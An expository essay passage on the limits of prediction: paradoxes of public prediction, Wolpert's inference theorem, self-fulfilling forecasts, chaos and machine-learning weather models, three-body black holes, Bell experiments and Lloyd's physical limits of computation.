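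In special relativity, the limit comes from the speed of light. Anything that happens at 11:00 within 60 light-minutes of the box could affect it by noon. But a predictor beside the box that announces its prediction at 11:59 can have received signals only from 11:00 events within 59 light-minutes. The shell between these distances is one light-minute thick, or about 18 million kilometres. A burst of radiation that left this shell at 11:00 could hit the box by noon, and the predictor could not have detected it before announcing its prediction.

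Dorst objects that a lucky guess could replace the knowledge the predictor lacks. If the predictor has collected every fact about some past moment, guesses correctly that the list is complete without knowing it, and calculates correctly, the paradox returns. Dorst also imagines a universe like the Game of Life but with clearly marked edges, so an inhabitant could explore all of it. Ismael's argument depends on particular laws and a particular structure of space and time, and it is doubtful that every possible universe has them.

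Shielding the box gives a further reason to doubt that missing information is the main obstacle. If a thick wall blocked radiation from reaching the box, nothing in the distant shell would affect which light flashed. A secret prediction would then be reliable, but a public one would still fail.

Dorst's own solution rests on a view of what laws of nature are. According to Humeanism, the laws are nothing more than a summary of everything that ever happens, including the announcement and the flash. So if the predictor guesses the laws, calculates correctly from the right past state and still announces a false prediction, its guess was not the correct summary. On the rival view, the laws already exist and control what happens next. Dorst compares this with finding a stone tablet in the garden that lists every future event. A reader who was going to show the prediction to the box would have to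 misread the tablet, however carefully they checked it, and nothing would explain why.

Dorst admits that his solution works only if there are not yet any facts about the future when the predictor makes its guess, and that this view of time is hard to reconcile with relativity.

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think there is nothing to solve. They consider someone who says, "I correctly predict that you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow", and adds that the listener will choose not to have eggs because of the prediction. The statement contradicts itself, whether or not the universe is deterministic. Dorst agrees that it is logically impossible for a perfect public predictor to meet a working box, but would still prefer an explanation, as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true.

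Another of Ismael's points seems enough to explain the failure without a theory of laws or time. Every route from the past to the flashing light goes through the announcement, so the predictor has to know what it will announce before it can calculate which light will flash. But its announcement is supposed to be the result of that calculation. The predictor could guess instead, and the guess may be right as long as it announces something else, but announcing the guess makes it wrong.

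### Gijsbers and the halting theorem

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to Turing's halting theorem. According to Takács, who supports him, Gijsbers argues that the paradox arises whether the predictor is embedded or external, and whether or not anyone reveals its prediction. A predictor uses some algorithm. If a system inside the universe can run the same algorithm, it can find out what the algorithm predicts and do the opposite, as the program D does in Turing's proof. Gijsbers concludes that even a mind outside the universe, with perfect knowledge of its deterministic laws, could not predict everything. Rummens rejected this argument in 2024, calling it, in Takács's account, a formal construction with no bearing on physical agents such as people.

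The two arguments have the same structure but concern different questions. As with the Game of Life, Turing's theorem limits an external computer only on questions with no time limit, and this question has one because the box flashes at noon. If the laws are computable, the external computer can simulate the universe up to that moment. A system inside the universe that tried to run the same simulation would also have to simulate itself. It would fall behind, so it could not learn the result before noon and act against it.

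The box also defeats predictors that Turing's theorem does not cover, because its one switch would reverse a hypercomputer's announcement as easily as a laptop's. The physicist Seth Lloyd used the halting problem to explain why people feel free. Ismael similarly replies that someone who could solve the halting problem and simulate their own decision in advance could still use the result to decide differently.

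The obstacle to predicting this machine is partly logical and partly physical. Logic rules out any P that equals not-P, but the argument also assumes that a signal can carry the prediction to the machine in time and that a switch can reverse it. These are physical premises, and the argument would not apply in a universe whose laws allowed no such switch. In our universe they are about as certain as any, since a modern computer contains billions of such switches.

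Philosophers have also used the paradox to defend free will. In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2024) argues against this use and denies that the paradox makes a deterministic universe fundamentally unpredictable. A box with one switch can defeat public predictions, but few people would say it has free will.

### Wolpert's inference devices

The mathematician and physicist David Wolpert proved a more general limit on predictors that are part of the world they predict. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert 2007) also applies this limit to instruments that observe the present and to records of the past. Wolpert begins with a set U of possible histories of the universe. Each history *u* covers all of space and time, including the device and the scientist who uses it.

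An inference device is a pair of functions (X, Y) on U.

- The setup function X gives the way the device is set up in each history, including the program, the data and the question it has to answer.
- The conclusion function Y gives the answer, which is +1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". Each answer occurs in at least one history.

Let Γ be any quantity that takes at least two values across the histories, such as tomorrow's weather. For each possible value γ, we can ask whether Γ(*u*) = γ. The correct answer, which we can call *f*_γ(*u*), is +1 if it does and −1 if it does not. The device weakly infers Γ if, for every value γ, there is a setting *x* that occurs in some history and guarantees the correct answer:

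Y(*u*) = *f*_γ(*u*) for every history *u* in which X(*u*) = *x*.

In a small example with four histories, the weather is wet or dry, and someone has set a device to answer either "Is it wet?" or "Is it dry?" If the device always answers correctly, it weakly infers the weather, because each question has a reliable setting. The definition requires only that the answer match the weather, not that the setting determine the weather.

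Wolpert then proves that for every device there is a quantity it does not infer, such as the negation of the device's own output, Γ(*u*) = −Y(*u*).

1. Take the question whether Γ(*u*) = +1. The correct answer is +1 when Γ is +1 and −1 when Γ is −1, so it is equal to Γ(*u*), which is −Y(*u*).
2. If the device inferred Γ, some setting would guarantee the correct answer to this question. In every history with that setting, we would have Y(*u*) = −Y(*u*).
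3. But Y(*u*) is either +1 or −1, and neither number equals its own negative. No setting can work, so the device does not infer Γ.

In ordinary language, the device must predict whether its own answer will be "no". If it answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer was not "no". If it answers "no", it is also wrong because its answer was "no".

### Why the theorem holds under any laws

The laws of physics determine which histories belong to U, but the proof does not depend on them. It requires only a device whose output takes two values. The theorem therefore holds even in a universe without chaos, quantum chance or a limit on signal speed, and it holds for hypercomputers. A device would fail even if someone stored the correct answer in its memory beforehand, because its output would still have to equal its own negation. The theorem also covers observation and memory, because the device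 may give its answer after the event in question.

Asking a device about its own output may seem like cheating, so Wolpert gives a version about the later state of the universe. Deterministic laws turn each 11:59 state in which the device displays "yes" into a noon state, and H is the set of those noon states. We ask the device whether the universe will be outside H at noon. If it answers "yes", the universe will be inside H, so the answer is wrong. If it answers "no", the universe will be outside H, so the answer is also wrong, provided that the laws never turn two different states into the same one. No extra box is needed, because the laws carry the effects of the answer forward.

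Wolpert also proves that for any quantity, some possible device infers it. A second computer may therefore correctly predict the output that the first one can't, so the theorem does not identify an event that no device can predict.

But two computers cannot both be infallible about each other if their settings are independent. Suppose that devices (X₁, Y₁) and (X₂, Y₂) each infer the other's output. Some setting of the first device then guarantees that it answers correctly whether Y₂ is +1, so Y₁ = Y₂. Some setting of the second guarantees that it answers correctly whether Y₁ is −1, so Y₂ = −Y₁. Because the settings are independent, both occur together in some history. In that history Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁, which is impossible.

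### How often a predictor is wrong

Under the definition of weak inference, a device fails to infer a quantity if it cannot guarantee the right answer to every question about it. The definition does not involve probability, so the theorem doesn't imply that predictors are often wrong, or wrong about anything people care about. A computer could correctly answer every question about eclipses, tides and disease and still be unable to answer correctly whether its next answer will be "no".

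To measure error rates, Wolpert has to assign probabilities to the histories. A device scores 1 on a question if its best setting always gives the right answer, and 0 if that setting does no better than a coin toss. Its accuracy is its average score over the questions. For two devices that each have two equally likely settings, chosen independently, Wolpert proves that the product of their accuracies in inferring each other is at most 1/4.

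Both devices can reach an accuracy of 1/2, for example by answering one of the two questions perfectly and guessing on the other. Each is then right 75 per cent of the time on average. The bound applies to devices that predict each other and places no general limit on how well either could predict the weather.

### Predictions that survive their own publication

A prediction that affects its subject can still be true. Ismael shows this with two questions to a computer. If we ask whether its next answer will be "no", either answer is wrong. If we ask whether its next answer will be "yes", either answer is right.

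Takács overlooks this possibility when she argues that nobody can predict their own decisions. She adapts an argument by the physicist Donald MacKay, who supposed that the brain works like a machine and pointed out that learning a prediction changes the brain's state. But a change in the brain need not change the decision. Someone who likes paella may well order it after reading a prediction that they will.

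Whether a public prediction can be right depends on how the prediction affects the outcome. Let *f*(*p*) be the outcome if someone announces the prediction *p*. The announcement is correct if *f*(*p*) = *p*, and such a *p* is called a fixed point of *f*. For the box with two lights, *f*(0) = 1 and *f*(1) = 0, so there is no fixed point.

Two papers published in 1954 applied this idea to society. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered predictions of prices, and the social scientist Herbert Simon considered elections. They showed that a correct public forecast can exist even though people may buy, sell or vote differently after hearing it. Such a forecast exists if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that the outcome doesn't jump when the forecast changes slightly.

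Suppose that a pollster publishes the share of the vote that a candidate will receive, and that some supporters stay at home if she seems likely to do well. Her actual share is

*f*(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.2*p*.

Each ten-point increase in the forecast therefore lowers her result by two points. A correct forecast satisfies *p* = 0.6 − 0.2*p*, so 1.2*p* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.5, which means she gets 50 per cent if the pollster announces 50 per cent. The pollster can also find this number by repeatedly calculating the result a forecast would produce and using that result as the next forecast.

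| Forecast | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | −12 points |
| 48% | 50.4% | +2.4 points |
| 50.4% | 49.92% | −0.48 points |
| 49.92% | 50.016% | +0.096 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The forecaster must do all of this before publishing, since the election takes place only once. Each error is one fifth as large as the one before, because a change in the forecast changes the result by only one fifth as much. If voters react more strongly, this method may not converge even though a fixed point exists.

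In general, a correct forecast of a single share exists whenever *f* is continuous. Shares lie between 0 and 1, so *f*(0) cannot be below 0 and *f*(1) cannot be above 1. The difference *f*(*p*) − *p* is therefore zero or more at *p* = 0 and zero or less at *p* = 1. Because *f* is continuous, the difference must be zero for some *p* from 0 to 1, and that *p* is a correct forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to predictions made up of several numbers.

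A machine that does the opposite of what is predicted can still have a fixed point, a prediction that comes true, if its output varies continuously. Suppose the two lights are replaced with one lamp whose brightness can be anything from 0 to 1, and the lamp responds to a prediction *p* with brightness 1 − *p*. It goes dark when full brightness is predicted and shines fully when darkness is predicted. A prediction of 0.5 is correct, because the lamp responds with brightness 0.5.

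### Reactions that jump

The argument fails if the reaction jumps. Suppose the candidate gets 60 per cent of the vote if the forecast is below 50 per cent, and 40 per cent if it is 50 per cent or more. Every forecast below 50 per cent is then too low and every other forecast is too high, so none is correct. The pollster is in the same position as the predictor facing the box.

Suppose the change is steep but continuous, so that her share falls in a straight line from 60 to 40 per cent as the forecast rises from 49 to 51. A forecast of exactly 50 per cent is then correct. But if the pollster forecasts 50.1 per cent, her share will be 49 per cent, so an error of 0.1 points in locating the fixed point makes the forecast wrong by 1.1 points. A fixed point may exist without anyone knowing the public's reaction well enough to find it.

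The result of any real election changes in jumps, because one voter cannot cast half a vote. If a million voters change their minds at different forecasts, each jump is only a millionth of the total, and by the same crossing argument some forecast comes within one vote of the result. If they all change at the same forecast, the jump may be too large for any forecast to be useful. The form of the prediction also matters. If the pollster may announce only the winner, and the public always turns against the announced winner, both possible announcements are false.

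Wolpert rejects an earlier claim that a prediction about someone's future cannot account for the effect of hearing it. He points out that engineers already handle this kind of feedback with the mathematics of adaptive control, which they use to design machines that adjust to the results of their own actions.

### What "accurate" can mean for a public prediction

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the computer scientist Juan Carlos Perdomo proved that an efficient algorithm can always make accurate predictions of social events, however the predictions affect the outcomes. "Accurate" here means that the predictions pass a chosen collection of tests that compare them with the outcomes on average. One test might check whether, among all the people given about a 70 per cent chance of finding work, about 70 per cent find it. Individual predictions can still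 be wrong, so the result does not contradict the example of the jump.

Predictions about the box with two lights can be accurate on average and still be wrong every time. Suppose the box now receives a probability that the green light will flash, and it flashes green if that probability is below 50 per cent and red otherwise. A forecaster tosses a coin before each round to decide whether to announce 49 or 51 per cent. The green light then flashes in about half the rounds, which matches the average forecast of about 50 per cent. The forecasts therefore pass a test that rounds them to the nearest ten per cent, but checking the two values separately shows that green always follows 49 and never follows 51. The forecasts are no use to someone who wants to know which light will flash next.

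Perdomo acknowledges that accurate predictions of this kind are often undesirable. A forecast can be accurate because it helped to cause a bad result. Suppose the share of a bank's customers who withdraw their money after a public forecast *p* is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The forecast is accurate at this function's fixed points, which are 0, 0.5 and 1. Nobody withdraws their money if the forecast is 0, but everyone does if it is 1, and the bank fails. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, so a forecaster who aims only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank.

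## Forecasting the weather and other chaotic systems

Weather forecasts become useless beyond a week or two, even though the weather, unlike voters, does not react to them. The main reason is chaos, in which small errors in describing the present grow rapidly into large errors about the future. A chaotic system can still be deterministic, and Laplace's imagined intellect could forecast such a system indefinitely because it would start with no error.

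### How long a forecast lasts

In 1963 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a three-equation model of rising warm air in which tiny changes to the starting numbers eventually led to completely different results. This sensitivity became known as the butterfly effect, although Lorenz had spoken of a sea gull. According to *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026), the butterfly came from Philip Merilees, who wrote the title of one of Lorenz's talks while Lorenz was abroad.

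To find out how far ahead anyone can forecast such a system, suppose that a forecast starts with a small error δ. In a chaotic system the error grows, on average, at a rate proportional to its own size, so after a time *t* it is δ*e*^(λ*t*). The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when the error reaches Δ, the largest error we can tolerate. Then δ*e*^(λT) = Δ, and taking natural logarithms gives

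T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Better measurements extend the forecast only modestly, because the initial error δ is inside the logarithm. Errors double in a time of (ln 2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ. Cutting the initial error a thousandfold extends the forecast by (ln 1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, which is about ten doubling times.

Suppose that errors double every day, that a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.5 degrees, and that we can tolerate 4 degrees. The error goes from 0.5 to 1, 2 and 4 degrees, so the forecast lasts three days. With an initial error a thousand times smaller, it lasts 13 days. Another thousandfold improvement extends it to 23 days.

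The formula follows from the equations of any system whose errors grow in this way, and it sets no maximum on T, since any T can be reached with a small enough initial error. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) makes the same point, but adds that people commonly assume such reductions in the initial error are infeasible. If nothing else limited forecasts, bad long-range forecasts would be due to a shortage of measurements, at least until the required precision stopped making physical sense. A 100-day forecast in the example would need a starting temperature correct to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. Temperature is an average over the motion of many molecules, so the air has no temperature to that many decimal places.

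### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is much harder to forecast than his three equations. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) describes this as a more severe form of unpredictability, which the physicist Tim Palmer named "the real butterfly effect". It arises because air moves in eddies of many sizes, from storm systems thousands of kilometres across to small gusts, and the small ones change faster. An error in the smallest eddies soon spoils the forecast of eddies twice their size, and then of still larger ones.

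In the standard theory of turbulence, the typical speed of an eddy of size *L* is proportional to *L*^(1/3). The time it takes to turn over is its size divided by its speed, so that time is proportional to *L*^(2/3). Halving the size therefore multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If an error takes a time τ to spread from eddies of half the largest size to the largest, it takes 0.63τ for the step before that, 0.63²τ for the one before that, and so on. An error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest after

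τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = τ/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ.

There are infinitely many steps, but their total duration is finite, as Palmer's 2004 essay *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* explains. The table uses an illustrative value of five days for τ.

| Size of the eddies where the error starts, compared with the largest | Time until the largest eddies are unpredictable |
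|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5.0 days |
| 1/4 | 8.1 days |
| 1/8 | 10.1 days |
| 1/32 | 12.2 days |
| 1/1,024 | 13.4 days |
| Infinitely small | 13.5 days |

Once we know every eddy down to about a thousandth of the largest size, all further improvements together add only about three hours.

*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* reaches the same conclusion by letting the growth rate depend on the size of the error. Suppose that an error of size ε grows at the rate λ = *a*ε^(−σ), where *a* and σ are positive constants, so that smaller errors grow faster. The time it takes to grow from δ to Δ is then

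T = (Δ^σ − δ^σ)/(*a*σ).

As δ shrinks to zero, T approaches Δ^σ/(*a*σ) and goes no higher. In the ordinary formula it grows without limit.

Both calculations concern simplified models. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of real fluids, are deterministic. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, Palmer (2024) writes only that forecasting with them beyond a fixed horizon "seems" impossible. In his 2004 essay, he treated whether such a horizon exists as an open mathematical question that could earn its solver a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

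Real air also has no eddies smaller than about a millimetre, because viscosity smooths them out. Lorenz's sum therefore stops after a finite number of steps, and below a millimetre or so errors grow as in ordinary chaos. This makes almost no practical difference. If the largest eddies are 5,000 kilometres across, it takes about 32 halvings to reach a millimetre, and the missing part of the sum in the table comes to less than half a second. The smallest eddies turn over in a fraction of a second, so each further thousandfold improvement in the measurements would extend the forecast by only a second or two.

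### Where the two weeks come from

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, although people often credit it to Lorenz. In an early computer model of the global atmosphere, errors doubled every five days, and extrapolating from this gave a limit of about two weeks. Lorenz's 1969 model gave a similar figure, but it left out important processes that drive large weather systems, a weakness he later acknowledged.

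More realistic simulations have changed the estimated limit only slightly. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that forecasts for the middle latitudes would be useful for about 15 days if they started with a tenth of today's error. In other simulations, errors stop growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts cancels some random errors and can extend skill to about 23 days.

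Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran a detailed physics-based model five times from starting states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. Within 12 hours, the energy of the differences in wind had increased about 100,000-fold. Because energy depends on the square of speed, the differences in wind speed had grown about 300-fold. Most of the thousandfold improvement in the starting states was therefore lost in half a day, whereas losing all of it would have taken ten days if errors doubled once a day.

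The differences between runs first grow in storm clouds, where the runs disagree completely after 6 to 12 hours. The differences then spread through waves and the air flowing out of the cloud tops, and reach the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. But Selz and Craig also cite an estimate that this process dominates only when the initial errors are below about 10 per cent of today's. Today's larger errors double in about a day, so better measurements would still improve forecasts considerably.

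### Tests with machine learning

Machine-learning weather models are trained on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather to predict how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. They do not solve the equations of fluid motion, and they run much faster than physics-based models. Researchers can also calculate how each number in the starting state affects the forecast. Vonich and Hakim used one of these models, Google's GraphCast, to look for starting states that produce forecasts that stay accurate for much longer.

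1. They gave GraphCast the reconstructed state of the atmosphere at some moment in 2020 and let it forecast the next two days.
2. They compared the forecast with what had actually happened.
3. They calculated which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error, and made those changes.
4. They repeated this many times, then lengthened the forecast by three days at a time and continued.

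Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting states of forecasts for 732 starting times, two for each day of the year, with forecasts of up to 14 days. At ten days, the adjustments reduced the mean squared error by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the adjustment to 32 days. These forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days by a common standard and showed some skill until day 33. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in reconstructions of the atmosphere's state. Vonich and Hakim argued that no starting state should produce forecasts this good if small-scale errors ruin every forecast after two weeks.

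Step 2 uses the weather that the model is supposed to predict, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. Voosen (2025), in *30-day forecast?*, reported that outside experts urged caution for this and other reasons. The adjusted states helped a different model, Pangu-Weather, much less. Its error fell by at most 21 per cent, at day four, when GraphCast's fell by 62 per cent. Some of the adjustments therefore probably compensated for GraphCast's own flaws instead of correcting the description of the atmosphere.

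Machine-learning models also lack the process thought to cause the limit. Selz and Craig tested six of them, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Tiny errors grew slowly from the start in some models and fast in others, but the fast growth came only from numerical noise. In two models, it disappeared when the same program ran on a different type of processor.

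In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They trained 12 neural networks of the same design on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times better than one trained on the complete data. But only the network with complete data showed rapid error growth like the butterfly effect.

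They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. In the one-hour version, small errors grew rapidly and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and his co-authors conclude that these models learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without reproducing the rapid error growth of the small motions. If so, slow error growth in a model is not evidence that errors grow slowly in the real atmosphere.

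In the most damaging follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim themselves adjusted GraphCast's internal numbers instead of the starting states for 36 starting times from 2017. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent when they adjusted the starting states. Adjusting the model separately for each day of the forecast reduced the error by 87 per cent. A close match with past weather therefore does not show that the adjusted starting state was closer to the truth.

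Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Measured by errors in large-scale pressure patterns, the benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14 to 21 per cent, but the benefit to GraphCast from the starting state alone fell from 79 to 31 per cent. They now say they are less certain that their 30-day result indicates a longer natural limit. Part of that result may be due to overfitting, which means adjusting a model so closely to particular past events that the result is a poor guide to new ones.

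Nobody has yet shown how to find such starting states before the weather happens. The usual estimate of the limit for detailed forecasts is still about two weeks, but it comes from simulations and could be somewhat too short. The limit also depends on what we want to predict. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere, which remain predictable for longer. By several measures, it outperformed the leading physics-based system at five to six weeks ahead.

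### Three black holes

Gravity can also produce chaos with only three bodies. In the solar system, chaos develops slowly. Errors grow by a factor of *e* about every 5 million years, so measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend a forecast by about 35 million years. Three bodies of similar mass at similar distances from one another can be far less predictable.

Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, simulated 1,212 arrangements of three equal masses that start at rest. The bodies fall together and swing around each other until one escapes. The researchers then reversed all the velocities and continued the simulation. Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so a perfect calculation would return the bodies to their starting positions. If the simulated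 bodies did not return, rounding errors had grown too large, and the researchers tried again with greater precision, using a program that can carry about 300 decimal places.

The fraction *f* of systems that failed the test fell slowly as the precision improved. For a numerical accuracy of ε, it followed the line

log₁₀ *f* = 0.029 log₁₀ ε + 0.15.

The researchers applied this to three black holes, each with the mass of a million Suns, about one parsec (3.26 light years) apart. A parsec is about 10⁵¹ Planck lengths. Setting ε to 10⁻⁵¹ gives log₁₀ *f* ≈ −1.33, so *f* is just under 5 per cent. In that fraction of systems, a change of less than one Planck length in the starting positions can alter the outcome. An error grows from a Planck length to a parsec after only about 170 doublings.

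The result depends on how much the system rotates at the start. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, simulated 12 groups of 2,048 systems with different amounts of rotation. The share of black hole systems sensitive to a change of one Planck length rose to about 30 per cent in the group with the most rotation. For systems of dust grains, the share was about 50 per cent, because an error needs fewer doublings to reach the size of a smaller system.

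Newton's equations alone do not make these systems "fundamentally unpredictable", as the papers call them, because positions in those equations can have any number of decimal places. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) describes simulations in which neighbouring starting positions differ by only 1/320 of a Planck length. The calculations still work at that scale, and some regions are chaotic while others are regular. Calling a system unpredictable in principle also requires the premise that nobody can know positions more precisely than to within a Planck length. *On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) takes that premise from some forms of quantum gravity, for which there is no experimental evidence.

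Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a better-tested premise, leads to a similar result. The more precisely we know a black hole's position, the less precisely we can know its velocity, and an error in velocity becomes an error in position over time. These black holes take roughly 24,000 years to cross the system. Over that time, the smallest possible combined error is about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ metres, or some 300,000 Planck lengths. By the same fitted line, an error of that size would make about 7 per cent of the systems unpredictable.

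The simulations also rely on Newton's equations being accurate enough. *The relativistic Pythagorean three-body problem* (Boekholt, Moerman and Portegies Zwart, 2021) added corrections from general relativity to a system of three bodies with masses in the ratio 3:4:5. When the unit of mass was between 10 million and 1 billion solar masses, every system ended early in a merger, so errors had less time to grow. With lighter bodies, most systems still ended with one body escaping.

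In practice, forecasts of such systems would fail because astronomers cannot measure a black hole's position to anywhere near a Planck length. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart also calculate that the gravity of other bodies in the universe usually disturbs a system by more than a Planck length.

### Quantum chance

Quantum mechanics makes some events unpredictable even when errors don't grow. It gives the probability that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, but two atoms in exactly the same quantum state can decay at very different times. Large numbers of atoms are still predictable. In a sample of 10²⁰ atoms, half will decay within one half-life, with a typical error of about one part in ten billion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* points out that parts of a world can be highly predictable even if the world is not deterministic.

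The outcomes might seem random only because physicists have overlooked some fact about each atom. Bell experiments test an idea of this kind. A source sends pairs of entangled particles to two distant laboratories, run by Alice and Bob. Each of them chooses at random between two measurements, and every measurement gives +1 or −1. Suppose that someone could predict the results in advance, with A₁ and A₂ for Alice's two possible measurements and B₁ and B₂ for Bob's. Then consider the quantity

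A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂).

B₁ and B₂ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The whole quantity is therefore 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages of up to 2√2, or about 2.83. In 2015, physicists in Delft measured about 2.42 with electrons 1.3 kilometres apart. They chose and measured so quickly that even a signal travelling at the speed of light could not have carried Bob's choice to Alice in time to affect her result.

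The calculation assumes that Alice's result does not depend on Bob's choice. In 2012 the physicists Eric Cavalcanti and Howard Wiseman showed that the ban on faster-than-light signals justifies this assumption for any results that people can predict. If Alice knew that she would get +1 when Bob chose his first measurement and −1 when he chose his second, she could immediately infer his choice from her result, so Bob could send her messages faster than light. If such messages are impossible, predictable results cannot depend on distant choices, and the average cannot exceed 2. The average measured in experiments does exceed 2, so nobody can predict all the results.

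Suppose someone can predict the result of every measurement for a share *q* of the pairs. Those pairs average at most 2, and the others average at most 4 because the quantity has four terms. For the overall average to reach 2.83, 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*) must be at least 2.83, so at most about 59 per cent of the pairs can be predictable.

The argument combines algebra, which is mathematics, with measured averages, which are evidence about our world. It also needs two physical premises, that nobody can send signals faster than light and that the choices of measurement are independent of anything that determines the results. Better measurements of the particles would not overcome the limit, and neither would a better theory if the premises held, because the argument does not assume that quantum mechanics is correct.

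The argument does not prove that the results happen by chance. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a deterministic theory that makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics. In it, every particle always has an exact position and a wave guides its motion, so the starting position and the wave determine the result. In a simple version of an experiment where a magnet sends particles up or down with equal probability, a particle goes up if it starts in the upper half of its wave and down if it starts in the lower half.

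Nobody can use this to predict the result, because learning which half the particle is in requires a measurement, which changes the wave. If the measurement shows that the particle is in the upper half, a narrower wave now guides it, and whether the magnet sends it up or down again depends on where it is within that wave. The theory assumes that particles are distributed within their waves according to the usual quantum probabilities. If this is true at one time, the equations keep it true afterwards, and no measurement can reveal more about a particle's position than its wave does.

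Bohm's theory can produce averages above 2 because the motion of one entangled particle can depend instantly on what happens to the other. Bob's choice can therefore affect Alice's result, but she cannot tell whether it did, because she does not know exactly where her particle started. If she knew the exact starting position, Bob could send her signals faster than light.

The equations of Bohm's theory do not require particles to have this distribution, so it is an additional assumption. The physicist Antony Valentini has suggested that this assumption may have been false in the very early universe. Particles that still had a different distribution could make some quantum results more predictable and allow faster-than-light signals, but nobody has found such particles.

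## How fast, large and cool a one-kilogram computer could be

Physics limits the accuracy of predictions as well as the speed, memory and energy use of computers. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the computing limits for an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He used only a few constants of nature and made no assumptions about the laptop's technology.

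### The least time for one step

To flip a bit from 0 to 1, a computer has to pass from one physical state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that an isolated quantum system with average energy E takes at least the time

t = πħ/(2E)

to do this. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the energy above the lowest that the system can have.

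The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels, and each part of the combination oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. Let *p*ₙ be the probability of finding the system at energy Eₙ. The state after a time t is perfectly distinguishable from the original only if the oscillations cancel, which means that

Σ *p*ₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ) = 0 and Σ *p*ₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ) = 0.

For every *x* ≥ 0, cos *x* is at least 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*). We can apply this to each energy level with *x* = Eₙt/ħ, multiply by *p*ₙ and add the results. The probabilities add up to 1 and the average energy is E, so

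Σ *p*ₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ) ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ) − (2/π) Σ *p*ₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ).

Both sums are zero when the states are distinguishable. This leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ), so t is at least πħ/(2E).

Some systems reach this limit. A system in an equal combination of states with energies 0 and 2E has average energy E. It becomes distinguishable from its starting state in exactly the minimum time, then takes the same time to return. A system that passes through a long sequence of mutually distinguishable states can go only about half as fast. An older, similar formula uses the spread of the energy instead of its average. That formula doesn't limit how fast a system with a given average energy can change, because the spread can be huge even when the average is small.

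### Operations per second

By Einstein's formula E = *mc*², one kilogram has an energy of 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all of it goes into logical operations, the computer can perform at most 2E/(πħ), or 5.4 × 10⁵⁰, operations per second. Splitting the work among many processors does not raise the total, because a million logic gates that share the energy equally each run a million times more slowly than one gate with all of it.

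Lloyd gives two reasons why ordinary laptops are far slower. Almost all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles, and they use billions of electrons to store a single bit. Small quantum computers that store a bit in the spin of one atomic nucleus flip it as fast as the theorem allows for the energy of the nucleus's interaction with a magnetic field, but that energy is tiny.

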